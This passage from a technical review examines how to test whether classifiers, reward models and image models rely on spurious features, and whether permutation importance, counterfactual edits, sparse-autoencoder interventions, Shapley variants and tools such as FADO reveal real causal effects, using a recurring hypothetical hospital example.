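They also measured the effect of this sharing on toxic comment detection. When they removed patterns together, all ten changed both classifiers' scores, and the pattern for interjections appeared to lower BERT's toxicity score by 24.3 points. When they removed only interjections and kept the other patterns, the change was no longer significant.

Edits can also change the correct answer by accident. A human reviewer examined 50 accepted rewrites from the inference task and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If one rewrite in ten did change the label, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by up to 10 percentage points on average, which is as large as several of the changes in the table. Label changes cannot easily explain the three patterns that affected only BERT,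 because they should have affected RoBERTa too. For the six patterns that affected both models, this comparison cannot rule out label changes, and neither can the three training runs, which all used the same rewrites.

Requiring edits to preserve the label matters most for sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to two sets of film reviews, where it found patterns such as the presence of "terrible" or "superb". Ten patterns in each set were strongly associated with the label, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Five in one set and eight in the other occurred often enough to test, and none had much effect on BERT, with average changes of 0.26 and 0.67 points.

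They expected this result and take it as a sign that the procedure works, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures and not a shortcut. But the editing rule makes the result likely whether or not BERT uses the words. To remove "terrible" from a review and keep it negative, the rewriter has to leave or add other signs of displeasure, which even a classifier that relies heavily on "terrible" can recognise. The result shows that BERT does not need these particular words, but it may still use them when they are present. Replacing "terrible" with "superb" would test that, but it would also change the correct label, so the output ought to change.

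Whether an edit must preserve the label depends on a prior judgement about which features belong to the task. This judgement is fairly clear for negation in the inference task, because a sentence can contradict another without a negation. For sentiment words, making the judgement amounts to deciding the answer in advance. The sentiment experiment also used only one classifier and one training run.

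### Rewriting twice

Side effects of editing can make a model appear to rely on a feature when it does not. This is a particular problem for reward models, which score chatbot answers and help train the chatbots. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the correlation stage of their procedure on a collection of preferred and rejected answers and found strong associations with length, formatting and apologies. They did not test a reward model with edits, so these results describe only the collection.

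Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, consider three ways to measure how a reward model responds to an attribute such as positive sentiment. The simplest compares the average rewards of positive and negative answers, but if the negative answers also contain more typing errors, the difference includes the effect of the errors. The second has a language model rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment and compares the two rewards. This keeps the topic constant, but GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors too, whatever it has been asked to change, so an original with errors differs from its rewrite in more than sentiment.

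Their method rewrites the answer a second time, back to the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites. Rewriting tidies both versions, so the effect of tidying cancels. In one of their examples, the original answer scores −7.6 and both rewrites score −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that changing the sentiment raises the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that the change in sentiment has no effect and that the side effects of rewriting account for the whole gain.

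Reber and colleagues prove that the average over many answers is correct under two assumptions:

- The side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction.
- The reward is the sum of one part that depends on the side effects and another that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone.

The first assumption is reasonable for typing errors but doubtful for length, since a rewriter may add explanations when it lengthens an answer and cut examples when it shortens one. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalised typing errors more in a cheerful answer than in a gloomy one. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions and don't claim that every rewriter or reward model meets them.

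They find that the choice of method changes the conclusions about leading reward models, and that much of the apparent preference for longer answers may come from the simple comparison. Double rewriting could also strengthen the inference experiments. A tester could put the negation back into the rewritten sentence and compare the two rewrites, instead of comparing the original with the first rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a related safeguard. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with people about a pair of answers and the suspected cause passes an edit test in both directions.

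### Edits to images

Image models can pick up shortcuts that have nothing to do with the anatomy, such as the marker that shows which side of an X-ray is the patient's left (*RoentMod*, 2025). A tester can paint over the marker, but changing the angle of the X-ray or a person's apparent age requires a model that generates a new image.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) present Detect, a tool that changes one internal setting of an image generator at a time. They call a feature spurious if changing it never changes the correct label but, for at least one pair of images, changes the classifier's score by more than a chosen threshold. When the classifier's task was to detect glasses, changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer.

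This definition resembles functional reliance, but it assumes that the two images differ only in the feature. The generator's settings separate attributes better than an alternative set does (0.75 versus 0.54 on a measure of separation), but still imperfectly, so an edit sometimes changes neighbouring traits too. Removing glasses, for example, may also alter the eyebrows or nearby shading. Detect treats such an edit as a change to the glasses and ignores the smaller effects. This is convenient for generating tests, but it could hide a reliance on eyebrows.

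Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured such side effects. Their generator edits an X-ray according to an assumed causal graph, and separate classifiers check the results. When they changed the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. The classifiers' result for effusion (fluid around the lungs) matched the patient's original status in only 72.6%. Some of these discrepancies are the classifiers' mistakes. But if an edit to the direction also changes the visible signs of effusion, a change in a diagnostic model's output does not show that the model relies on the direction.

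Even so, the edits exposed a shortcut that a medical classifier's accuracy had not revealed. With the most biased training data, the edits changed the classifier's predictions at a rate of 0.593. Adding edited images to the training data reduced the rate to 0.115. Training and testing used the same kind of edit, so part of the improvement could come from the classifier learning to ignore traces that the generator leaves.

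A tester can also remove the legitimate feature and leave the confounded one in place, which is often easier than the reverse. An unchanged output can then reveal a shortcut. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that still reported medical devices, such as tubes, after an edit had removed them from the X-ray. Devices and effusion tended to occur together in the data, so the classifier had probably learned to infer the devices from the effusion. A classifier retrained with edited images correctly reported that the devices were absent.

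### Changing a network's internal features

A tester with access to a network's internal calculations can skip the generator and change the feature inside the network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity at some layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often interpret a direction, for example as "the name Mike". The tester can then strengthen, weaken or remove that direction and run the rest of the network.

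Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, apply this to a network that sets the prices and winners of auctions. They first record which economic quantity, such as revenue, correlates with each internal feature found by an autoencoder. They then multiply the feature by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and measure the quantity again. A feature passes only if the quantity moves in the predicted direction at every step and the overall trend is significant. This separates features that change the quantity from those that only correlate with it. The baseline is the autoencoder's reconstruction at a multiple of 1, rather than the untouched network, because the reconstruction itself alters the results slightly.

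Internal features interfere with each other. A dictionary contains far more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap (inner product) of 0.3, raising the first feature by 10 also raises the reading along the second by 3. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives an upper limit on the resulting error in the output. The part due to the intervention grows with the square of the change and with the average squared overlap between directions.

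Miller and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, adapted a language model to it, and swapped the internal features for men's names in arithmetic problems. Across 3,960 swaps, the model used the new name 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but they note that a name has no bearing on the arithmetic. Swapping a feature that the answer depends on would be a harder test.

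Internal features also affect one another from layer to layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes experiments that replaced selected features in one layer of an image model with their median values and measured the later features linked to them. On a summary measure, the later features weakened by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features. An internal feature therefore also has a direct influence, measured by holding the later features constant, and a total influence, measured by letting them respond.

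An internal intervention also doesn't test the link between the object and the model's internal representation of it. Turning off a direction that seems to represent a hospital's scanner can show that the direction affects the diagnosis. To show that the scanner's style affects the diagnosis, the tester still has to change the style in the image.

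## From the model's reliance to causes in the world

Every test so far, including object edits, measures only the predictor's output, not what happens to the patient. If the records leave out the true cause of the outcome, even the best possible predictor can respond strongly to a feature that has no effect on that outcome.

### When the records omit the cause

Suppose the hospital never recorded blood values, so the ward score is the only input. The best predictor is 0.9·x2, with an average squared error of 0.29. Shuffling the ward scores raises the error by 1.62, and the mean squared output change is also 1.62. Conditional permutation importance is 1.62 as well, because there are no other features to condition on. But the outcome is still the blood value plus noise, so moving a patient to another ward would not change it.

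In a third hypothetical hospital, the wards do affect patients, perhaps because some have better nursing. The outcome there is 0.9·x2 plus noise with a variance of 0.29.

| | Blood value omitted | Wards affect patients |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ward score and outcome | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Best predictor | 0.9·x2 | 0.9·x2 |
| Permutation importance | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Mean squared output change | 1.62 | 1.62 |
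| Effect on the outcome of raising a patient's ward score by 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The ward scores and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both hospitals, so any calculation from the records, or from a predictor trained on them, gives the same result in both, apart from sampling error. Telling the hospitals apart requires knowing how patients come to be in their wards, which more records or a better test of the predictor would not reveal.

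Raskutti and colleagues simulate a case like this, in which six recorded features are noisy readings of six hidden variables that determine the outcome. The recorded features are important by every definition the paper considers except the causal one.

### When a model's response reflects a cause

A partial dependence plot shows a predictor's average output under an input intervention, for a series of values of one feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for this average matches the earlier one for E[Y | do(X = x)], with f(x, XC) in place of E[Y | x, XC], where XC stands for all the other inputs. A tester can draw the plot for any predictor, but the formula for the real effect requires XC to meet Pearl's back-door criterion, which has two parts:

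- The feature does not affect any variable in XC.
- XC blocks every back-door path, which is a path between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature.

If the predictor is also close to E[Y | X], the two averages agree and the plot shows the feature's effect on the outcome.

If the blood value produces the outcome in the original hospital, the back-door path runs from the ward score back to severity, then to the blood value and the outcome. Including the blood value as an input blocks this path. The predictor x1 has a flat plot for the ward score, which is correct. The average of the two features has a slope of 0.5, which is wrong because that predictor is not accurate enough. The predictor 0.9·x2 has a slope of 0.9, which is wrong because nothing blocks the path, even though this is the best predictor available without the blood value.

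Zhao and Hastie tried this on the Boston Housing data with three kinds of tree model. Their plots suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxide pollution until it reaches a certain level, and then drop. To read the drop as an effect of pollution, they had to assume that pollution affects none of the other recorded features and that those features block every back-door path. They call these assumptions subjective and leave open whether the drop is causal. They say such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

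A feature can act through other inputs. In the same data, houses further from the main employment centres cost more on average, but the random forest's predictions fell with distance when the other inputs stayed fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that distance lowers prices directly but raises them indirectly, for instance through lower crime. With crime held constant, the model's response shows at best the direct effect.

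*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* tries to manage with less causal knowledge. It proves that the average change in a model's output when one input changes is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, under four conditions:

- The records contain every relevant variable.
- No input is an effect of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the probabilities of the outcome given the inputs exactly.
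- Every independence in the data reflects the causal structure, which rules out effects that happen to cancel.

An expert can often judge the second condition without knowing how the features affect each other. For example, a biologist may know that genes influence a protein without knowing which genes influence which. The first condition, which fails when the hospital omits the blood value, is much harder to verify.

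The paper allows some hidden causes, but only by relaxing what counts as success. If a direct cause is hidden and the records contain one of its effects, the paper accepts that effect as a substitute. This is reasonable for judging whether a model has picked up a real signal, but unsuitable for finding confounded features, because a ward score that merely reflects severity would count as a correct discovery.

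In simulations with 10,000 cases each, agreement between the features that changed the output and the true direct causes was mostly above 93% when all variables were observed. It ranged from 84% to 99% when some variables were hidden but had recorded causes or effects, and from 69% to 86% when hidden causes had neither. The printed formula for agreement can never give less than 100%, so the figures are probably the share of true causes found. That share would not fall when features were wrongly identified as causes, which is the main concern with a confounded feature.

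Accuracy does not show whether a model relies on direct causes either. In a test on simulated car-insurance records, a logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost of a claim with 98.6% accuracy. The six inputs that most affected the regression's output all described direct causes, but only three of the forest's top six did.

Randomisation supplies the missing knowledge more directly. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a lottery assigns patients to wards, the ward score is associated with the outcome if and only if it affects the outcome. The proof assumes that each patient's recorded outcome is the one their assigned ward would produce, and that the lottery covers all the ward scores of interest. It requires knowledge of how the assignment worked, but not a causal graph.

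This result concerns the association between one feature and the outcome, so it does not by itself show that a predictor responds correctly to that feature. An accurate predictor may ignore a ward that affects patients only through another input. Reliance on the ward is not proof of an effect either, since an inaccurate predictor may rely on a ward that has none. An analyst who wants to learn the ward's effect from a predictor should leave out inputs that the ward can change and check that the predictor is accurate.

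Even a real effect may depend on how people currently act. Zhao and Hastie describe an algorithm that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Using the model to justify giving asthmatics less care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

### Conditioning on a proxy for the confounder

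Analysts often have only a noisy measurement of a confounder. In its documentation for the *xplainfi* package, mlr-org simulates 1,000 cases in which a hidden confounder affects a noisy proxy, a feature called x1 (unrelated to the hospital's blood value) and the outcome. The feature x1 and a third, independent feature also have their own effects on the outcome. One random forest predicts the outcome from these three recorded features, and a second also receives the confounder.

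| Feature | Ordinary shuffle | Redrawn given the proxy | Redrawn given all other features | Second forest: ordinary shuffle | Second forest: redrawn given the confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3.844 | 1.715 | 1.698 | 1.669 | 0.544 |
| Proxy | 1.084 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.143 | 0.015 |
| Independent feature | 1.589 | 1.597 | 1.562 | 1.433 | 1.437 |
| Confounder | – | – | – | 1.677 | 0 |

Redrawing x1 conditional on the proxy, a case of relative feature importance, lowers x1's importance score by 55% and barely changes the independent feature's score. According to mlr-org, this partly isolates x1's effect, but some confounding remains because the proxy is noisy; conditioning on the true confounder reveals the direct effect.

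The last claim goes too far. A redraw takes place after training, so it can't change what the forest has learned. The first forest was trained without the confounder and will have attributed some of the confounder's influence to x1. The difference between the two forests under the same ordinary shuffle, 3.844 against 1.669, is better evidence of confounding, because it suggests that the second forest relies less on x1 when it has the confounder. Nor is 0.544 an effect size, since a stronger correlation would lower it, as with any conditional redraw.

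In the hospital example, the ward score can keep a large weight when the model has only a noisy proxy for the blood value. If the laboratory records the blood value with an error of variance 0.25, as in the earlier variation, the best predictor is about 0.43 times the recorded blood value plus 0.51 times the ward score.

| Blood value in the records | Best predictor's weight on the ward score | Ordinary permutation importance | Conditional permutation importance |
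|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| With error | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ward has no effect on patients in any of the three rows. Adding the noisy blood value reduces the ward's spurious importance, and conditioning on that value reduces the score further, but neither step brings the score to zero. The hospital can't tell from the remaining 0.18 alone how much of it is spurious. It would also need to know the size of the laboratory's error, for example from measuring the same samples twice.

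### Importance that comes from other features

Adding more features does not always bring a model's response closer to the causal effect. *cc-Shapley* gives an example in which a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, with no common cause.

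A good predictor nevertheless uses both inputs. By the formula, a reading of 140 means a 93% probability of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 60, but only 2% if it was 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Changing only the breakfast input therefore changes the output a lot, and shuffling it increases the error. Someone who interpreted the change in output as a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

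Glucose, like length of stay in the earlier ward example, is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Breakfast is a suppressor, because it improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. A model that uses a suppressor is working properly, so high importance is not evidence of a fault, a cause or even a confounder.

Colliders can also reverse the apparent direction of a real effect. In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the risk. Body mass index and diabetes both affected the two blood-sugar measurements among the other features, so conditioning on those measurements created a negative association between them that outweighed the positive one.

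Looking at each feature alone avoids this problem but misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two coin tosses in the exclusive-or example. *cc-Shapley* therefore keeps the other features, but instead of conditioning on them, it calculates what would happen if someone set them. It still observes the feature under study. Setting glucose cuts its links to breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. Body mass index regains its positive association with risk.

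This correction worked in tests on 3,000 random linear systems, even though an algorithm had to infer the causal graph from the data. The algorithm could do this because the systems were linear, had non-normal noise and contained no hidden common causes. In general, the method needs a known graph and assumes there are no confounders outside it.

The correction also leaves ordinary confounding in place. Suppose the blood value determines both the outcome and, in part, the ward, and the hospital records everything. For a patient with a ward score of 1, knowing only that score raises the expected outcome by 0.9, and the method credits the ward score with half of this, 0.45. The method is meant to recognise features that are informative without being causes, such as symptoms of a disease. An auditor who wants to know whether changing the ward would help patients has to intervene on the ward score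 as well.

### Comparing sensitivity across environments

Data from several places or periods can supply some of the missing information. In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) propose a score for trained models called the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio. They assume that the causes of the outcome have the same distribution and the same effect everywhere, while features that are only associated with the outcome vary between places such as hospitals, perhaps because their equipment is calibrated differently.

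The tester chooses one environment as a reference and, in each other environment, replaces a feature's values with values drawn from the reference. The average absolute change in the model's output is the sensitivity for that environment. The feature's score is the variance of these sensitivities divided by the square of their mean. For a linear predictor under the stated assumptions, the score is zero for causes and positive for the other features.

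Suppose the average ward score is 1 higher in a second hospital than in the reference hospital and 2 higher in a third, while blood values have the same distribution in all three. For any linear predictor that uses both inputs, the blood value gets a result of 0 and the ward score gets about 0.04. The predictor's weight on the ward score multiplies every sensitivity equally, so it cancels in the ratio.

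Vlontzos and colleagues present this as a strength, since the score can flag a feature with a small weight. It also means that, for a linear model, the score measures only how the feature's distribution varies between environments, so the analyst could calculate it without the model. If the third hospital simply had sicker patients, blood values would shift and the score would flag a real cause. A confounded feature with the same distribution in every environment would pass as a cause.

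The method needs at least three environments, and the shifts must not all be the same distance from the reference. If the second hospital's ward scores were 1 higher than the reference and the third's 1 lower, the method would give that feature a score of 0. In simulations that met the assumptions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, the method's score separated causes from other features perfectly. When the distances were equal, it did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

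Results on real data were weak. Vlontzos and colleagues divided 17,379 bicycle-rental records into five periods and used domain knowledge to class eight of the 12 features as causes. On average, 75% of the seven features that the best versions of their method ranked as most causal were among these eight, compared with 67% for seven features chosen at random. On wine data, the four versions scored between 50% and 57%, compared with 55% for random choice. The bicycle data also violated the method's main assumption, because temperature was one of the eight causes and its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between periods.

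### Estimating effects from a table

Another approach estimates causal effects from the records without using the predictor. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated tables with known causal structure. For each feature, the network learned to estimate how much the average outcome would change, in standard deviations of the outcome, if someone raised the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. Given a new table, the network returns an estimate for every feature at once.

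A network gives the same answer for two identical tables, however much it is trained. In the hospital without blood values, the true effect of the ward score on this scale is 0, and in the hospital whose wards affect patients it is about 1.72. Flaxman and colleagues prove that the ideal network returns the average effect over all the causal structures that could have produced the table, with each structure weighted by how plausible it is given the network's training. If these two hospitals were the only possibilities and equally likely, the network would return 0.86 for both, which is wrong for each.

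The network can do better when the data contain traces of their causal structure. In linear systems with non-normal noise, for example, the shape of the distribution can reveal which variable affects which. On simulated tables of this kind with five features, FADO's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.43 for permutation importance, which is not designed to estimate them. With normal noise FADO's correlation fell to 0.79, and with hidden confounders it was 0.83. These simulations resemble the ones used in training, so they don't show how accurate the network would be on causal structures unlike those in its training data.

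A harder test combined real features with simulated outcomes and added columns that had no effect, so the correct estimate for each added column is 0. The table gives the range of these columns' average estimates across the simulated settings, ignoring sign.

| Added column | FADO | Ordinary regression on all columns |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
| Proxy for a true cause | 0.18 to 0.53 | 0.008 to 0.016 |
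| Noisy copy of a hidden confounder | 0.34 to 0.81 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Copy of the outcome with changes | 0.35 to 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.86 |

Plain regression did better than FADO on the confounded features in the second and third rows. Flaxman and colleagues explain that the regression includes the true causes, which absorb the association. They nevertheless conclude that FADO reliably gives proxies an effect of zero, which is inconsistent with these figures. FADO's clearest advantage was on columns derived from the outcome, but its errors there were still large.

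FADO failed on a column of that kind in data from a real experiment. A retailer had randomly chosen which customers received a marketing e-mail and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a noisy copy of the visit record to the data. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this copy and −0.01 for the e-mail, so a retailer following the estimates would have dismissed the e-mail, the only column known to be a randomised treatment.

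FADO did better on 124 other randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. But random assignment had already removed the confounding in those trials, so the simple difference between the treated and untreated groups estimates the effect without any network. Resampling the data can help identify unreliable estimates, since those that varied more between samples tended to have larger errors. It would not help in the hospital without blood values, because every large sample there leads to the same wrong answer.
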